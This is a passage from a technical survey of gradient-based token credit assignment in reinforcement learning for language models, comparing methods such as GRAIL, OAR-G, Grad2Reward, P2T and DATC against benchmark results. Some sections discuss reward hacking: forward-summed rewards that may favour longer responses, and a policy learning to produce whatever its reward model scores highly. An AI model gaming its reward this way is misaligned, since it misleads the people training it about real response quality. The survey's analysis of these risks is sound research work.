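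Tang and colleagues also used this finding to develop a training method that gives extra weight to probable tokens in wrong rollouts and improbable tokens in correct ones. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the method averaged 48.7% across five benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for DAPO and 42.5% for GRPO. The method doesn't measure each token's influence on the answer, so a gain like GRAIL's is possible without doing so.

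However, the fixed rule has limits. Updates shrink as a token's probability approaches 1, so an answer token with a probability of 0.99 and a weight of 5 still gets only a tenth of the update of a neutral token with a probability of 0.5. The rule should therefore matter most when the model was unsure what to put in the box. Clipping also stops the penalty once the token's probability has fallen by 20%, however large the weight. Finally, an answer might have only three tokens out of a thousand, whereas Tang and colleagues changed a fifth of all tokens.

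GRAIL also raises the total penalty on wrong rollouts only slightly. If the log-scores are roughly normal, clipping raises the average weight to about 1.04, and three answer tokens in a rollout of 1,000 add about 0.01. Tang and colleagues got their best results by giving wrong rollouts twice the weight of correct ones, a far larger change.

The GRAIL paper has no control that separates the two effects. One such control would give answer tokens a weight of 5 and every other token a weight of 1. Another would give answer tokens a weight of 1 and keep the gradient weights for the other tokens. The paper also has no run with random or shuffled weights, although Li and colleagues and Khandoga and colleagues had both included random weights in earlier experiments.

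### Taking the gradient at a deeper layer

The closest thing to such a control is an experiment on where the backward pass should stop. GRAIL takes the gradient at the token embeddings, before the first layer. Pala and colleagues also took it at three later points in Qwen3-4B, using each token's vector at that point in place of its embedding. They applied the weights to all rollouts.

| Where the gradient is taken | Average accuracy | Average without the AIME and AMC |
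|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 58.15 | 57.6 |
| First hidden layer | 56.01 | 57.0 |
| Middle hidden layer | 55.05 | 56.7 |
| Penultimate layer | 53.41 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, for comparison | 55.20 | 56.5 |

Presumably all four runs kept the same hand corrections, including the weight of 5 on answer tokens. If so, that weight isn't enough to produce a gain, because two of the runs did worse than GRPO, and the quality of the scores must also matter. However, misleading scores could have done enough harm to hide a benefit from the answer weight. The experiment also didn't test the variant with the largest gains, which weights only wrong rollouts.

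Accuracy fell at every step, even without the two smallest benchmarks. According to Pala and colleagues, this is because a reasoning token can affect the answer only if attention carries information from its position to the positions where the model predicts the answer. Near the top of the model, few attention layers remain to do this, so the gradient misses most of the token's effect.

This explains the poor result at the penultimate layer better than the drop at the beginning. Moving from the embeddings to the first hidden layer leaves out only one of dozens of layers, yet the result fell by 2.1 points. Moving from there to the middle leaves out many more, but the result fell by only another 1.0. Most of the first drop came from the AIME and AMC, so it may be noise. It may also have happened because, after the first layer, the vector at a position already contains information from earlier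 tokens, so its score no longer reflects one token alone.

### The comparison with OAR-G

Pala and colleagues also trained both Qwen3 models with OAR-G.

| Model | GRPO | OAR-G | GRAIL, all rollouts | GRAIL, wrong rollouts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.20 | 57.39 | 58.15 | 58.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.72 | 55.75 | 58.79 | 62.04 |

The paper compares OAR-G with the GRAIL results in the last column and reports that GRAIL leads by 1.47 and 6.29 points. But OAR-G weights all rollouts, and the version of GRAIL that also does so leads by 0.76 and 3.04 points, roughly half as much.

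On Qwen3-4B, OAR-G beat GRPO by 2.2 points, close to the gains Li and colleagues found with their own models, but on Qwen3-8B it scored 2.0 points below GRPO. These results come from a competitor's implementation of OAR-G, and the paper gives GRAIL's settings but not the noise level, threshold or boost used for OAR-G. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a poor threshold alone put OAR-G well below GRPO. The Qwen3-8B result could therefore reflect a real weakness, a poor setting or an unlucky run.

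Pala and colleagues suggest that OAR-G's noisy signal can become misaligned with the verifier on long solutions. But GRAIL computes its scores by differentiating the likelihood of whatever answer the model gave, which doesn't involve the verifier either.

Li and colleagues had earlier tried three outcome definitions in their masking test, and the likelihood of the answer did worst. It reached 77.3% on MATH500, against 78.4% for the averaged scores and 78.0% for the next-token scores. They suggest that a single likelihood misses changes elsewhere in the answer distribution. The differences are about a point and they report no repeat runs, so this is weak evidence against differentiating the likelihood of the answer, as GRAIL does.

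The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of gradient, because the two methods also turn scores into weights differently. OAR-G can reduce a token's weight to zero and rescales the weights to average 1, while GRAIL never goes below 0.5 and doesn't rescale. GRAIL also includes the hand corrections. To find out which gradient is better, a researcher would have to put both sets of scores through the same weighting formula.

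### High weights at both ends of the response

Pala and colleagues averaged GRAIL's weights by relative position in the reasoning. The profile is U-shaped, with peaks in the first and last tenth. In the middle, the average weight is about 1 or slightly lower in correct rollouts and higher in wrong ones.

They attribute the two peaks to position rather than meaning. Every later token can attend to the first tokens, and the last tokens come just before the answer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) found support for this explanation in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They averaged the size of the input gradient at each position over 1,000 web texts, which had no reasoning to score, and still found a U-shape in Qwen3-8B-Base. For Falcon-RW-7B, an older model, they predicted the profile closely from attention weights that depended only on position.

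The U-shape can even appear before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in a language model with random weights. In such a model, each position attends about equally to itself and everything before it. An early token can therefore reach the output through many more chains of positions than a late one. With $H$ layers of pure attention, the influence at relative position $x$ in a long text is

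$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With three layers, this is 4.5 for a token 5% of the way through the text and 0.24 for one halfway through. The peak at the end comes from residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry the last token's vector directly to the top. But these two features don't guarantee a U-shape. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) gives simple counterexamples, including one in which their effects cancel at the ends and leave a peak in the middle.

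GRAIL therefore probably gives some opening tokens extra credit just because they come first. Subtracting the average log-score at each position before standardising would remove much of this bias, but Pala and colleagues don't report trying it.

They hypothesize that the middle is higher in wrong rollouts because the gradient concentrates on the tokens around an error made partway through the solution. Everything after the error depends on it. This would also explain why weighting wrong rollouts worked best. But the profile is an average over many rollouts, so it can't show whether the weights in any one rollout concentrate around an error. The whole middle would rise if the weights concentrated around errors at different places in different rollouts, but also if every token there had a slightly higher weight.

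The higher weights in the middle could also come from the standardisation. Tokens with a score of zero raise the weights of all the others, by 0.09 on average in the 200-token example. If wrong rollouts have a larger share of their text after the answer, their reasoning tokens will get higher weights even if the gradient doesn't identify any errors. A direct test would be to mark the first mistake in each wrong solution and check whether the tokens around it have higher weights than others at similar positions.

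## Gradients taken through a judge or a reward model

GRAIL and OAR-G differentiate the policy's own answer, so a token can score highly for supporting a wrong answer. Three other methods from 2026 instead differentiate a measure of quality, such as a judge's verdict or a reward model's score. The backward pass works the same way, but the sign of a token's score becomes useful because it estimates whether the token made the response better or worse. The estimate inherits any errors of the judge or reward model.

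### A useful sign from an imperfect scorer

In the failed cookie solution, differentiating the likelihood of the wrong answer, 56, may give high scores to both the correct equation and the bad multiplication. A good reward model would rate the solution lower without the equation and higher without the bad multiplication. Its gradient could therefore give the equation a positive score and the multiplication a negative one. This approach also works for tasks such as medical advice, which have no short final answer.

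However, a reward model's score can depend on wording as well as quality, and so can its gradient. *reWordBench* (2025) tested leading reward models on inputs altered in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better, and found that even minor changes substantially reduced their accuracy, sometimes to well below chance. One model with 27 billion parameters reversed its ranking of two responses when only a few words changed.

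A wrong score from a reward model harms both ordinary GRPO and token-level methods. Token-level methods can also go wrong when the score is right, because the reward model may have based it on the wrong tokens. Developers usually train reward models on judgements of whole responses or steps, which don't specify which tokens should matter. *reWordBench* found that training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, even to other kinds of changes. This training might also improve the gradients, but none of the three methods uses it.

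### Sharing out a judge's verdict

In Grad2Reward, Zhang and colleagues' method for open-ended questions, the judge outputs True or False for each criterion on a list. Each criterion has a weight $w$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, such as wordiness. Because the judge is a copy of the original policy, the policy doesn't learn from a stronger model.

For each criterion that the response meets, a backward pass from the log-probability of the verdict gives a gradient $g_t$ for every token of the response. The method takes the dot product with the token's embedding and converts the results into shares of the reward:

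$$b_t = g_t \cdot e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t\, w$$

It then adds up each token's rewards across the criteria and divides by the sum of the positive weights. If a response meets none of the criteria, all its tokens get zero reward, so the method can't locate what went wrong.

The shares $\alpha_t$ add up to 1 and are never negative, so a token that made the judge less likely to accept a good response gets a small reward instead of a penalty. *SCAR* (2025) avoids this by using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one part of a response over all combinations of the other parts. These values add up exactly to the reward model's score and can be negative. But they take far more computation, because an exact calculation requires a score for every combination. There are 8 combinations for "I like apples", the example in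 *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, and more than a million for a text of 20 tokens.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the shares are, but Zhang and colleagues don't give its value. If the scores in a response range from −0.1 to 0.1, the largest share is only 22% larger than the smallest at a temperature of 1, but hundreds of millions of times larger at 0.01. The same gradients can therefore produce nearly equal rewards or put almost all the reward on one token.

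### Summing rewards forward

Grad2Reward doesn't train each token on its own reward. It first adds up the rewards from that token to the end of the response:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

Summing over later tokens is standard in reinforcement learning, because an action should get credit for what it leads to. The sum also partly makes up for a weakness of input gradients, which measure a token's direct effect but miss its effect on what the model writes next. But it credits a token with everything that follows, whether or not the token caused it.

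As a result, early tokens get more credit than late ones. Suppose a response of five tokens earns a reward of 1, and the tokens' shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The sums from each token to the end are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The third token had the largest effect on the verdict, but it gets less credit than the two before it. When all the rewards are positive, no token can get more credit than an earlier one, whatever the gradient scores are.

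Grad2Reward then subtracts the average of these sums over all tokens in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are good and earn 1, the other half are bad and earn 0, all have the same length, and the shares are equal. GRPO would give every token in a good response an advantage of +1 and every token in a bad one −1. Under Grad2Reward, the first token of a good response gets +2.32, but the last quarter of the response gets negative advantages. Its final token gets about −0.77, the same as every token in a bad response.

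Part of this cancels out over many rollouts. If every token the policy could choose at a given position gets the same bonus or penalty, the policy's choice there doesn't change on average. But stopping and continuing don't get the same bonus. If a response ends at its 200th token, that token gets only its own small share of the reward, whereas it gets about half the reward if the response continues to 400 tokens and earns the same total. The method therefore seems to favour longer responses even when they are no better. Longer responses also have more chances to meet the criteria. Zhang and colleagues don't report how response length changed.

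The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) covers work that identified summing future rewards as a primary cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better. Using the minimum of the future rewards instead of their sum substantially reduced reward hacking.

Zhang and colleagues compared a math version of their method, Grad2Reward, with PURE, which uses this minimum. Grad2Reward averaged 43.5% on six benchmarks and PURE averaged 42.2%. Grad2Reward solved one more problem than PURE on the 2025 AIME, the same number on the 2024 AIME and two fewer on the AMC. The math version adds a reward model's score for the whole response to the last token's reward, so the full score counts towards every token's sum. The extra credit for early tokens then matters less, and the math results provide little evidence about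 its effect on open-ended questions.

### Results on open-ended questions

Zhang and colleagues tested on 500 questions from HealthBench and 500 from ResearchQA, a set of academic questions. A separate 30-billion-parameter model graded the responses. They also included RuscaRL in the comparison, which rewards whole responses and uses the criteria to guide the policy's exploration.

| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | GRPO | RuscaRL | Grad2Reward |
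|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.2-3B | 44.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.5 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| ResearchQA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.2 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| ResearchQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.9 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| ResearchQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

Grad2Reward beat GRPO by 3.2 to 5.0 points on HealthBench and by 0.4 to 3.0 points on ResearchQA. It also beat GRPO when a second grader, from another company, scored the answers. On each of two other benchmarks, RuscaRL scored slightly higher than Grad2Reward for one model.

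These gains could come from the gradient scores or from summing the rewards forward. Zhang and colleagues would have needed a run with equal or shuffled shares to separate the two. Their comparison with gradient norms gives a partial answer, because all the runs in it summed rewards forward. On HealthBench, both norms did slightly worse than GRPO, so the gain seems to have come from the dot product. On ResearchQA, the norms scored 55.6 and 54.9, about the same as the dot product's 55.0, so the gain over GRPO may have come from the forward sum.

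A better judge helped only a little. When the 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge instead of a copy of itself, its HealthBench score rose from 44.5 to 45.9 and its ResearchQA score from 55.0 to 55.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small model can judge its own responses well enough. The small gains could also mean that the training isn't very sensitive to the quality of the token scores.

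One example in the paper gives reason to doubt the judging. A user travelling to an unspecified tropical area asks which malaria medicine to take. The trained policy's response is longer and better organised than the baseline's, and the paper praises its accuracy. But the response contradicts itself. It first describes chloroquine as ineffective against one of the two main malaria parasites, then as effective against most strains. It also describes another drug, mefloquine, as effective against both parasites but not recommended where one of them is common. A judge that checks one criterion at a time can easily miss such contradictions, and a gradient taken through its verdicts can't correct them.

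### A small bonus within each step

Wu and colleagues start from the step scores of a process reward model. Their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), gives more of a step's reward to the tokens that most affected it. It estimates each token's influence $I_i$ on the step's score to first order, using a null token, one with no relevant content, as the baseline. If $R_s$ is the score of step $s$, the reward of token $i$ in that step is

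$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}$$

with $\eta = 0.5$. The method adds this reward to the token's usual GRPO advantage.

The main ablations used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over seven math benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 48.0% |
| Final answer and step scores, equal within each step | 50.6% |
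| P2T, padding token as the null token | 53.8% |
| P2T, mean of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| P2T, zero vector | 51.4% |
| P2T, end-of-turn marker | 50.3% |

The second row is a useful control that Grad2Reward lacks. Of the 5.8-point gain, 2.6 points came from the step scores and 3.2 from distributing them unequally within steps. P2T also beat GRPO on every benchmark for four other models, one of which works with images, but these comparisons don't separate the two effects.

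The choice of null token made a large difference. With a zero vector, which turns the estimate into gradient × input, only 0.8 of the 3.2 points remained. The end-of-turn marker did slightly worse than equal shares. Wu and colleagues suggest that this marker affects the score because it marks a response as complete, which is related to what the reward model judges. They also point out that the reward model never received zero vectors or average embeddings during training. Padding tokens almost never occur inside a solution, but the model has received them elsewhere.

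The formula does not seem able to produce differences this large. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 within a step, so the average weight in a step of 100 tokens is 0.01. Multiplying that by 0.5 gives an average bonus of 0.5% of the step's score. If the score is 0.8, every token gets 0.8 from the first term, and the average token gets a bonus of 0.004. A token with ten times the average influence gets a bonus of 0.04. In a correct rollout with a GRPO advantage of +1.73, that token's total is 2.57, compared with 2.53 without the bonus.

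The bonus could matter more if steps were very short or if one token had most of the influence. Even then, one would expect the effect to grow with $\eta$. Instead, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 53.5% when $\eta$ went from 0 to 0.25, then stayed between 53.2% and 53.8% as $\eta$ increased to 1. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that the method is robust, but it could also mean that something else differed between the runs. They report no repeat runs for these comparisons.

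The two published versions of the paper also describe different settings. The details above come from the October 2026 revision. In the version that Wu and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, the weights are a softmax of signed scores, and the token reward counts only a tenth as much for the Qwen2.5 models. With those settings, the average bonus in a 100-token step would be about eight times smaller still. Yet the two versions report identical scores on every math benchmark that their main results share.

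The conflict also affects the finding about signs. The revision gives 53.8% for ignoring the sign and 52.6% for keeping it. The CVPR version gives the same two numbers for integrated gradients and the plain first-order estimate, respectively. If the CVPR labels are right, the main result needed several backward passes, and there is no evidence about the sign. The revision may have corrected a mistake, but it doesn't mention one. Until someone repeats the experiment, the comparison is weak evidence that ignoring the sign is better.

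That finding would be surprising if it held up, because a method that ignores the gradient's sign reinforces a small mistake in a good step more strongly than the filler around it.

P2T's accuracy also depends on the quality of its process reward model. With three such models, it was 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0%. The paper reports the result of dividing step scores equally among tokens for only one of the three, so the differences could come from the scores themselves or from how the gradients divided them.

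### The value of changing a probability

Hu and colleagues object that the importance of a token isn't the same as the value of training on it. Training makes a token more or less likely, shifting probability from or to the other tokens the policy might have written, rather than replacing the token with padding. If a word is essential to a response but a synonym would do just as well, shifting probability from the synonym to the word would gain nothing.

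Their method, Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), therefore estimates how much the reward would change if GRPO updated the probabilities at one position. Let $f_t$ be the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to the embedding of token $t$, and let $W_b$ be the embedding of any token $b$ in the vocabulary. To first order, the advantage of writing $b$ instead of a typical draw from the policy is

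$$C_t(b) = f_t \cdot \Big(W_b - \sum_c p_t(c)\, W_c\Big)$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the policy gave to token $c$. One gradient thus gives a rough value for every token the policy could have chosen.

The next step is to find how the reward depends on the logits, the policy's next-token scores. Because the chain rule can't be applied through the random draw of a token, Hu and colleagues use a standard workaround called a straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the actual token, but the backward pass treats its embedding as if it moved with the probability-weighted average of all the embeddings. The derivative of the reward with respect to the logit of $b$ is then

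$$g_t(b) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, p_t(b)\, C_t(b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale by which GRPO divides the rewards in the group. GRPO changes the logits in proportion to the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability. If the sampled token is $a$, this gradient is

$$k_t(b) = \mathbf{1}[b = a] - p_t(b)$$

It is positive for the sampled token and negative for all the others. The directional credit of the token is the inner product of the two gradients:

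$$d_t = \sum_b g_t(b)\, k_t(b) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[p_t(a)\, C_t(a) - \sum_b p_t(b)^2\, C_t(b)\Big]$$

If $d_t$ is positive, making the token more likely should raise the reward. Multiplying $d_t$ by the rollout's advantage $A$ gives the predicted benefit of the actual update, up to a constant. In a bad rollout, $A$ is negative, so the predicted benefit is greatest for tokens with a negative $d_t$.

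With only two possible tokens, the formula becomes simple. If the policy gave the sampled token probability $p$ and the reward model's estimate for it is higher by $\Delta$ than for the alternative, then

$$d_t = \frac{2p(1-p)^2\, \Delta}{\sigma}$$

The table applies this to three invented tokens, with $\sigma = 1$.

| Token | Fall in score if blanked out | Probability | Fall in score with the alternative | Directional credit |
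|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensible word | 3 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.001 |
| One of two synonyms | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The better of two claims | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

A masking test would rank the first two tokens highest. DATC gives them almost no credit, because the policy gives the first a probability near 1 and nothing depends on the second. DATC gives credit where the policy gives more than one option substantial probability and the reward model scores one of them higher. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is but not whether the token mattered, which is all that masking influence measures.

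DATC standardises the credits within each response and converts $A d_t$ into weights with a softmax. It adjusts the temperature so that the weights average 1 and each is between 0.25 and 4. Line breaks and the token that ends the response keep a weight of 1. The extra computation increased total training time by 5.7% to 9.1%.

### Testing whether the right tokens get the weight

In their most detailed tests, Hu and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B-Base after brief training on example responses, then trained it on general instructions with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both measure how often a judge prefers the policy's responses to reference responses, but Arena-Hard uses more difficult requests from real users. RED, another method in the comparison, rewards each token by how much the reward model's score changes when the token is added.

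| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00% | 3.15% | 3.75 |
| GRPO | 37.39% | 28.49% | 10.87 |
| P2T | 36.40% | 29.68% | 10.96 |
| RED | 13.21% | 22.30% | 6.14 |
| DATC | 49.57% | 39.31% | 13.35 |
| DATC, shuffled weights | 32.62% | 26.99% | 10.73 |
| DATC, no direction | 1.53% | 1.23% | −4.02 |

Shuffling each response's DATC weights among its tokens lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 17 points, to below that of GRPO, so unequal weights alone don't explain DATC's gain. The experiments with OAR-G and GRAIL did not include this control. DATC's results varied little between three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points on AlpacaEval.

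The run without direction, which collapsed, replaced $d_t$ with the product of the lengths of $g_t$ and $k_t$, which is never negative. It ended with a reward below that of the original model, −2.54. Other methods that ignore the sign won't necessarily collapse. This run still multiplied the score by the advantage, so in bad responses it put the most weight on the tokens that mattered least. These included tokens the policy was almost certain of, such as the endings of words, and penalising them heavily may have damaged the policy's fluency. P2T and GRAIL instead put more of the penalty on influential tokens.

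P2T did about as well as GRPO, perhaps because its bonuses were too small. If P2T treats a whole response of 500 tokens as one step, its average bonus is 0.1% of the reward, so it would train the policy in almost the same way as GRPO. The result could also support the objection that importance is the wrong thing to measure, but the size of the bonuses is a simpler explanation. DATC can make one token's weight 16 times as large as another's, so to compare the two signals fairly, Hu and colleagues would have needed to put the P2T scores through DATC's weighting formula.

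DATC's advantage was smaller in the other three settings. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 9.7% to 12.6% for the base Llama-3.1-8B model and from 21.6% to 27.1% for the instruction-tuned version. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, the gain was 0.9 points, less than the standard deviation between seeds. All the ablations were run in the setting where DATC worked best.

A higher reward also didn't always mean much better responses. For the Llama base model, DATC raised the reward model's score from 4.55 to 11.80. Relative to the typical spread of scores in each setting, this is a larger improvement than for the Qwen base model, but Llama gained only 2.8 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 12.2 for Qwen. Llama, the smaller model, may have been too weak to beat the reference responses. It may also have learned to produce whatever its reward model scores highly, which is a risk for any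 method that closely follows a reward model's gradient.

Human judgements suggest that the improvement on the Qwen base model was real. Seven people compared responses to 120 new prompts without knowing which method had produced each response. DATC's response won on 78 prompts, GRPO's on 20, P2T's on 18 and RED's on 4.

The derivation assumes that training can adjust the probabilities at each position independently, but every update changes weights that all positions share. To check how much this matters, Hu and colleagues made one real update with DATC and one with GRPO on each of 100 batches, then compared DATC's predicted advantage with an estimate based on the actual weight changes. DATC had the advantage in all 100 batches, and the correlation between the predicted and estimated advantages was 0.59. The test therefore shows that the prediction partly holds when positions share weights.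 But both advantages were calculated from the same reward model gradient, so the test doesn't show that this gradient correctly predicts how the reward would change if the tokens changed.

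## How closely gradient scores match counterfactual tests

An input gradient estimates how a model's output would change if a token changed, so researchers can check it by changing the token and comparing the result. They have mostly done this outside reinforcement learning. Gradient scores identified influential tokens much better than chance on solutions to math problems, but sometimes did worse than chance on other kinds of text.

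### Replacing one token at a time

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of scores used in training, checking both OAR methods on 500 correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Base. At each position, they replaced the token with the model's second most probable token and had the model generate the rest, always using the most probable token. If the new answer was wrong, they labelled the original token causal. They then ranked each solution's tokens by score and measured recall, the share of causal tokens in the top K% of the ranking.

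OAR-P had the highest recall, followed by OAR-G, entropy and random order. The paper plots the recall curves but doesn't state their values, so this is evidence for the ranking but not for the size of the differences.

Recall also doesn't show how many of the top tokens are false alarms. That depends on how common causal tokens are:

$$\text{precision} = \text{recall} \times \frac{\text{share of tokens that are causal}}{\text{share of tokens selected}}$$

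If 12% of tokens are causal and the top 20% of the ranking contains 60% of them, only 36% of the tokens in that top 20% are causal. In the main training runs, OAR boosted the top 60% of tokens, if its threshold was a percentile. If 12% of tokens were causal there too, at most one in five boosted tokens would be causal.

The 12% is roughly the upper end of the range that *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* reports under a stricter rule, which counts a token as causal only if the second and third choices both lead to a wrong answer. Trying only the second choice labels more tokens causal, but this may not matter much. When Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on critical tokens alone, average accuracy was 59.2% with the stricter rule and 58.7% with only the second choice, compared with 52.8% for training on all tokens.

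Noise in the labels is a bigger problem. Changing any token, even a filler word, makes the model start a new attempt from that point, and the new attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the token. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, ten of which decide the answer, and new attempts fail 5% of the time for other reasons. The test will then also label about ten of the other 190 tokens causal. A perfect score would rank the ten decisive tokens first, but they would be only about half of the tokens labeled causal, so recall over the top ten would be about 50%. This noise probably affects early tokens more, because the model has to rewrite more text after them.

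The test can also label an influential token irrelevant. If replacing the token lowers the chance of success from 95% to 60%, the most probable continuation may still be correct, and the test will then detect no change.

The test also measures a token's total effect, while OAR-P and OAR-G estimate the direct effect. The next line repeats the result of 8 × 8, so a low score for the second 8 would count as a miss even if it estimated the direct effect correctly. OAR-P has this problem too, so the gap between OAR-P and OAR-G is a better measure of the gradient estimate's quality than the gap between OAR-G and perfect recall.

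Finally, the test covers only correct solutions by a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. In training, both OAR methods also weight wrong rollouts, and GRAIL got its best results by weighting only those. A test for wrong rollouts would have to check whether replacing high-scoring tokens leads to a correct answer more often than replacing other tokens does.

### Which version of the answer to measure

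Li and colleagues also ran this test on the three substitutes for the answer distribution that they had tried for masking. The scores averaged across the answer had the highest recall, followed by the next-token scores at the end of the text, then the log-probability of the answer. Accuracy after training followed the same order.

| Representation of the answer | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores across the answer | 92.0% | 78.4% |
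| Next-token scores at the end | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 91.0% | 77.3% |

With three options, two unrelated rankings agree one time in six, and the accuracies are within about a point of each other. The comparison also changes both the representation and the measure of influence. For the two versions based on scores, Li and colleagues used a KL divergence, which is high whenever masking changes the distribution in any direction. For the log-probability, they used the fall in its value, which is negative if masking makes the answer more likely. A token that made the answer less likely could therefore rank near the top with the first two versions and at the bottom with the third.

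All of these scores came from masking, and a gradient might approximate one representation much better than another. The results therefore don't show which representation is best for a gradient, or that GRAIL was wrong to differentiate the log-probability.

### Estimates compared with the exact change

A cleaner test compares a gradient estimate with the exact change it approximates. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* while developing MIST, a method for shortening a model's reasoning. MIST scores every token in a solution, deletes the lowest-scoring ones and fine-tunes the model on the shortened text.

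MIST combines two scores, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls when a token's internal state (the vectors the model computes at its position) is set to zero. Sufficiency is how much that log-probability rises when the model gets the question without the reasoning and the token's state is inserted at the last position. MIST estimates both to first order. For necessity, the estimate at each layer is the dot product of the gradient and the state, which is gradient × input with an internal state in place of the embedding. MIST then adds up the estimates across layers, giving more weight to layers whose updates push the model towards the correct answer.

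Zhao and colleagues compared the estimates with the exact interventions on GSM8K problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The table gives the share of top tokens that the two methods had in common.

| Score | Agreement on the top 30% | Agreement on the top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 72% | 81% |
| Sufficiency | 68% | 76% |
| Chance | 30% | 50% |

In a solution of 200 tokens, the necessity estimate would get about 43 of the top 60 tokens right and 17 wrong. The paper doesn't give a correlation, but the agreement implies one if both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed. For the top half, the relationship is

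$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. An agreement of 81% corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, and the figure for the top 30% implies almost the same value. For sufficiency, the implied correlation is roughly 0.75. These are good estimates for one or two backward passes, though a method that gives extra credit to the top 30% of tokens would still give more than a quarter of it to the wrong ones.

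Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the estimates were the right size, using eight solutions. They shrank a token's state at one layer by varying amounts and compared the fall in the answer's log-probability with the gradient's straight-line prediction. The median result was within about 10% of the prediction, even when the state was reduced to zero. But this result covers only the quarter of token and layer combinations with the largest effects. The median can also be close to the prediction when individual results are far off in both directions, which would explain why the rankings still disagree.

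The results may not apply to the methods used in training. An estimate at a late layer approximates only the few layers above it, while a gradient at the embeddings approximates the whole model. MIST gives most of its weight to late layers, so its estimates could be more accurate than those of GRAIL or OAR-G. MIST also keeps the sign of the dot product, which GRAIL and OAR-G discard.

The choice of counterfactual test mattered more than the error of the estimate. On 100 solutions to harder problems from MATH, Zhao and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency exactly and found a rank correlation of −0.07 between them. The top 30% of tokens by one measure included only 28% of the top 30% by the other, slightly below the 30% expected by chance. A gradient estimate can therefore agree well with the test it approximates but barely predict the result of another reasonable test. The weak correlation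 that Bogdan and colleagues found between direct and total effects of sentences is consistent with this.

On GSM8K, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on solutions shortened using MIST's scores made its responses 21% shorter and reduced its accuracy by 2.4% compared with training on full solutions. A method that ranks tokens by the size of the gradient at one late layer reduced length by 9% and accuracy by 11.9%. This fits earlier evidence that the dot product works better than the gradient norm, but MIST also uses many layers and a second score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dot product.

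### Gradient scores against random choices

Removing any tokens usually disrupts a model's output, so a large drop after removing the top-scoring ones means little without a comparison. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on five models, using short prompts that made one word more likely than another. They replaced all the tokens with spaces and restored them in order of their scores, so a better ranking should raise the probability of the expected word sooner. Gradient × input scored about a percentage point higher than the gradient norm on four of the models and the same on the fifth. On GPT-2, the average probability was 64.7% against 63.7%. Their own method, which tracks how the model's predictions change as tokens are added, reached about 70%. The main comparison has no random ranking, so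 it doesn't show how much better than chance the gradients did.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the tokens a method scored highest with tokens chosen at random. It kept the top 20% of tokens, deleted the rest and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. It then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beat, so 50% is no better than chance.

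The tests used seven models and 500 examples from each of four English tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive (short reviews in SST-2, long ones in IMDB), whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and what a news story is about (AG News). The table gives the win rates of gradient scores for five of the models.

| Task | GPT-2 | LFM2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
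|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0% | 41.8% | 42.4% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| IMDB | 42.6% | 54.0% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 91.4% |
| e-SNLI | 29.5% | 45.3% | 83.7% | 97.2% | 53.9% |
| AG News | 48.7% | 49.6% | 44.2% | 42.2% | 55.1% |

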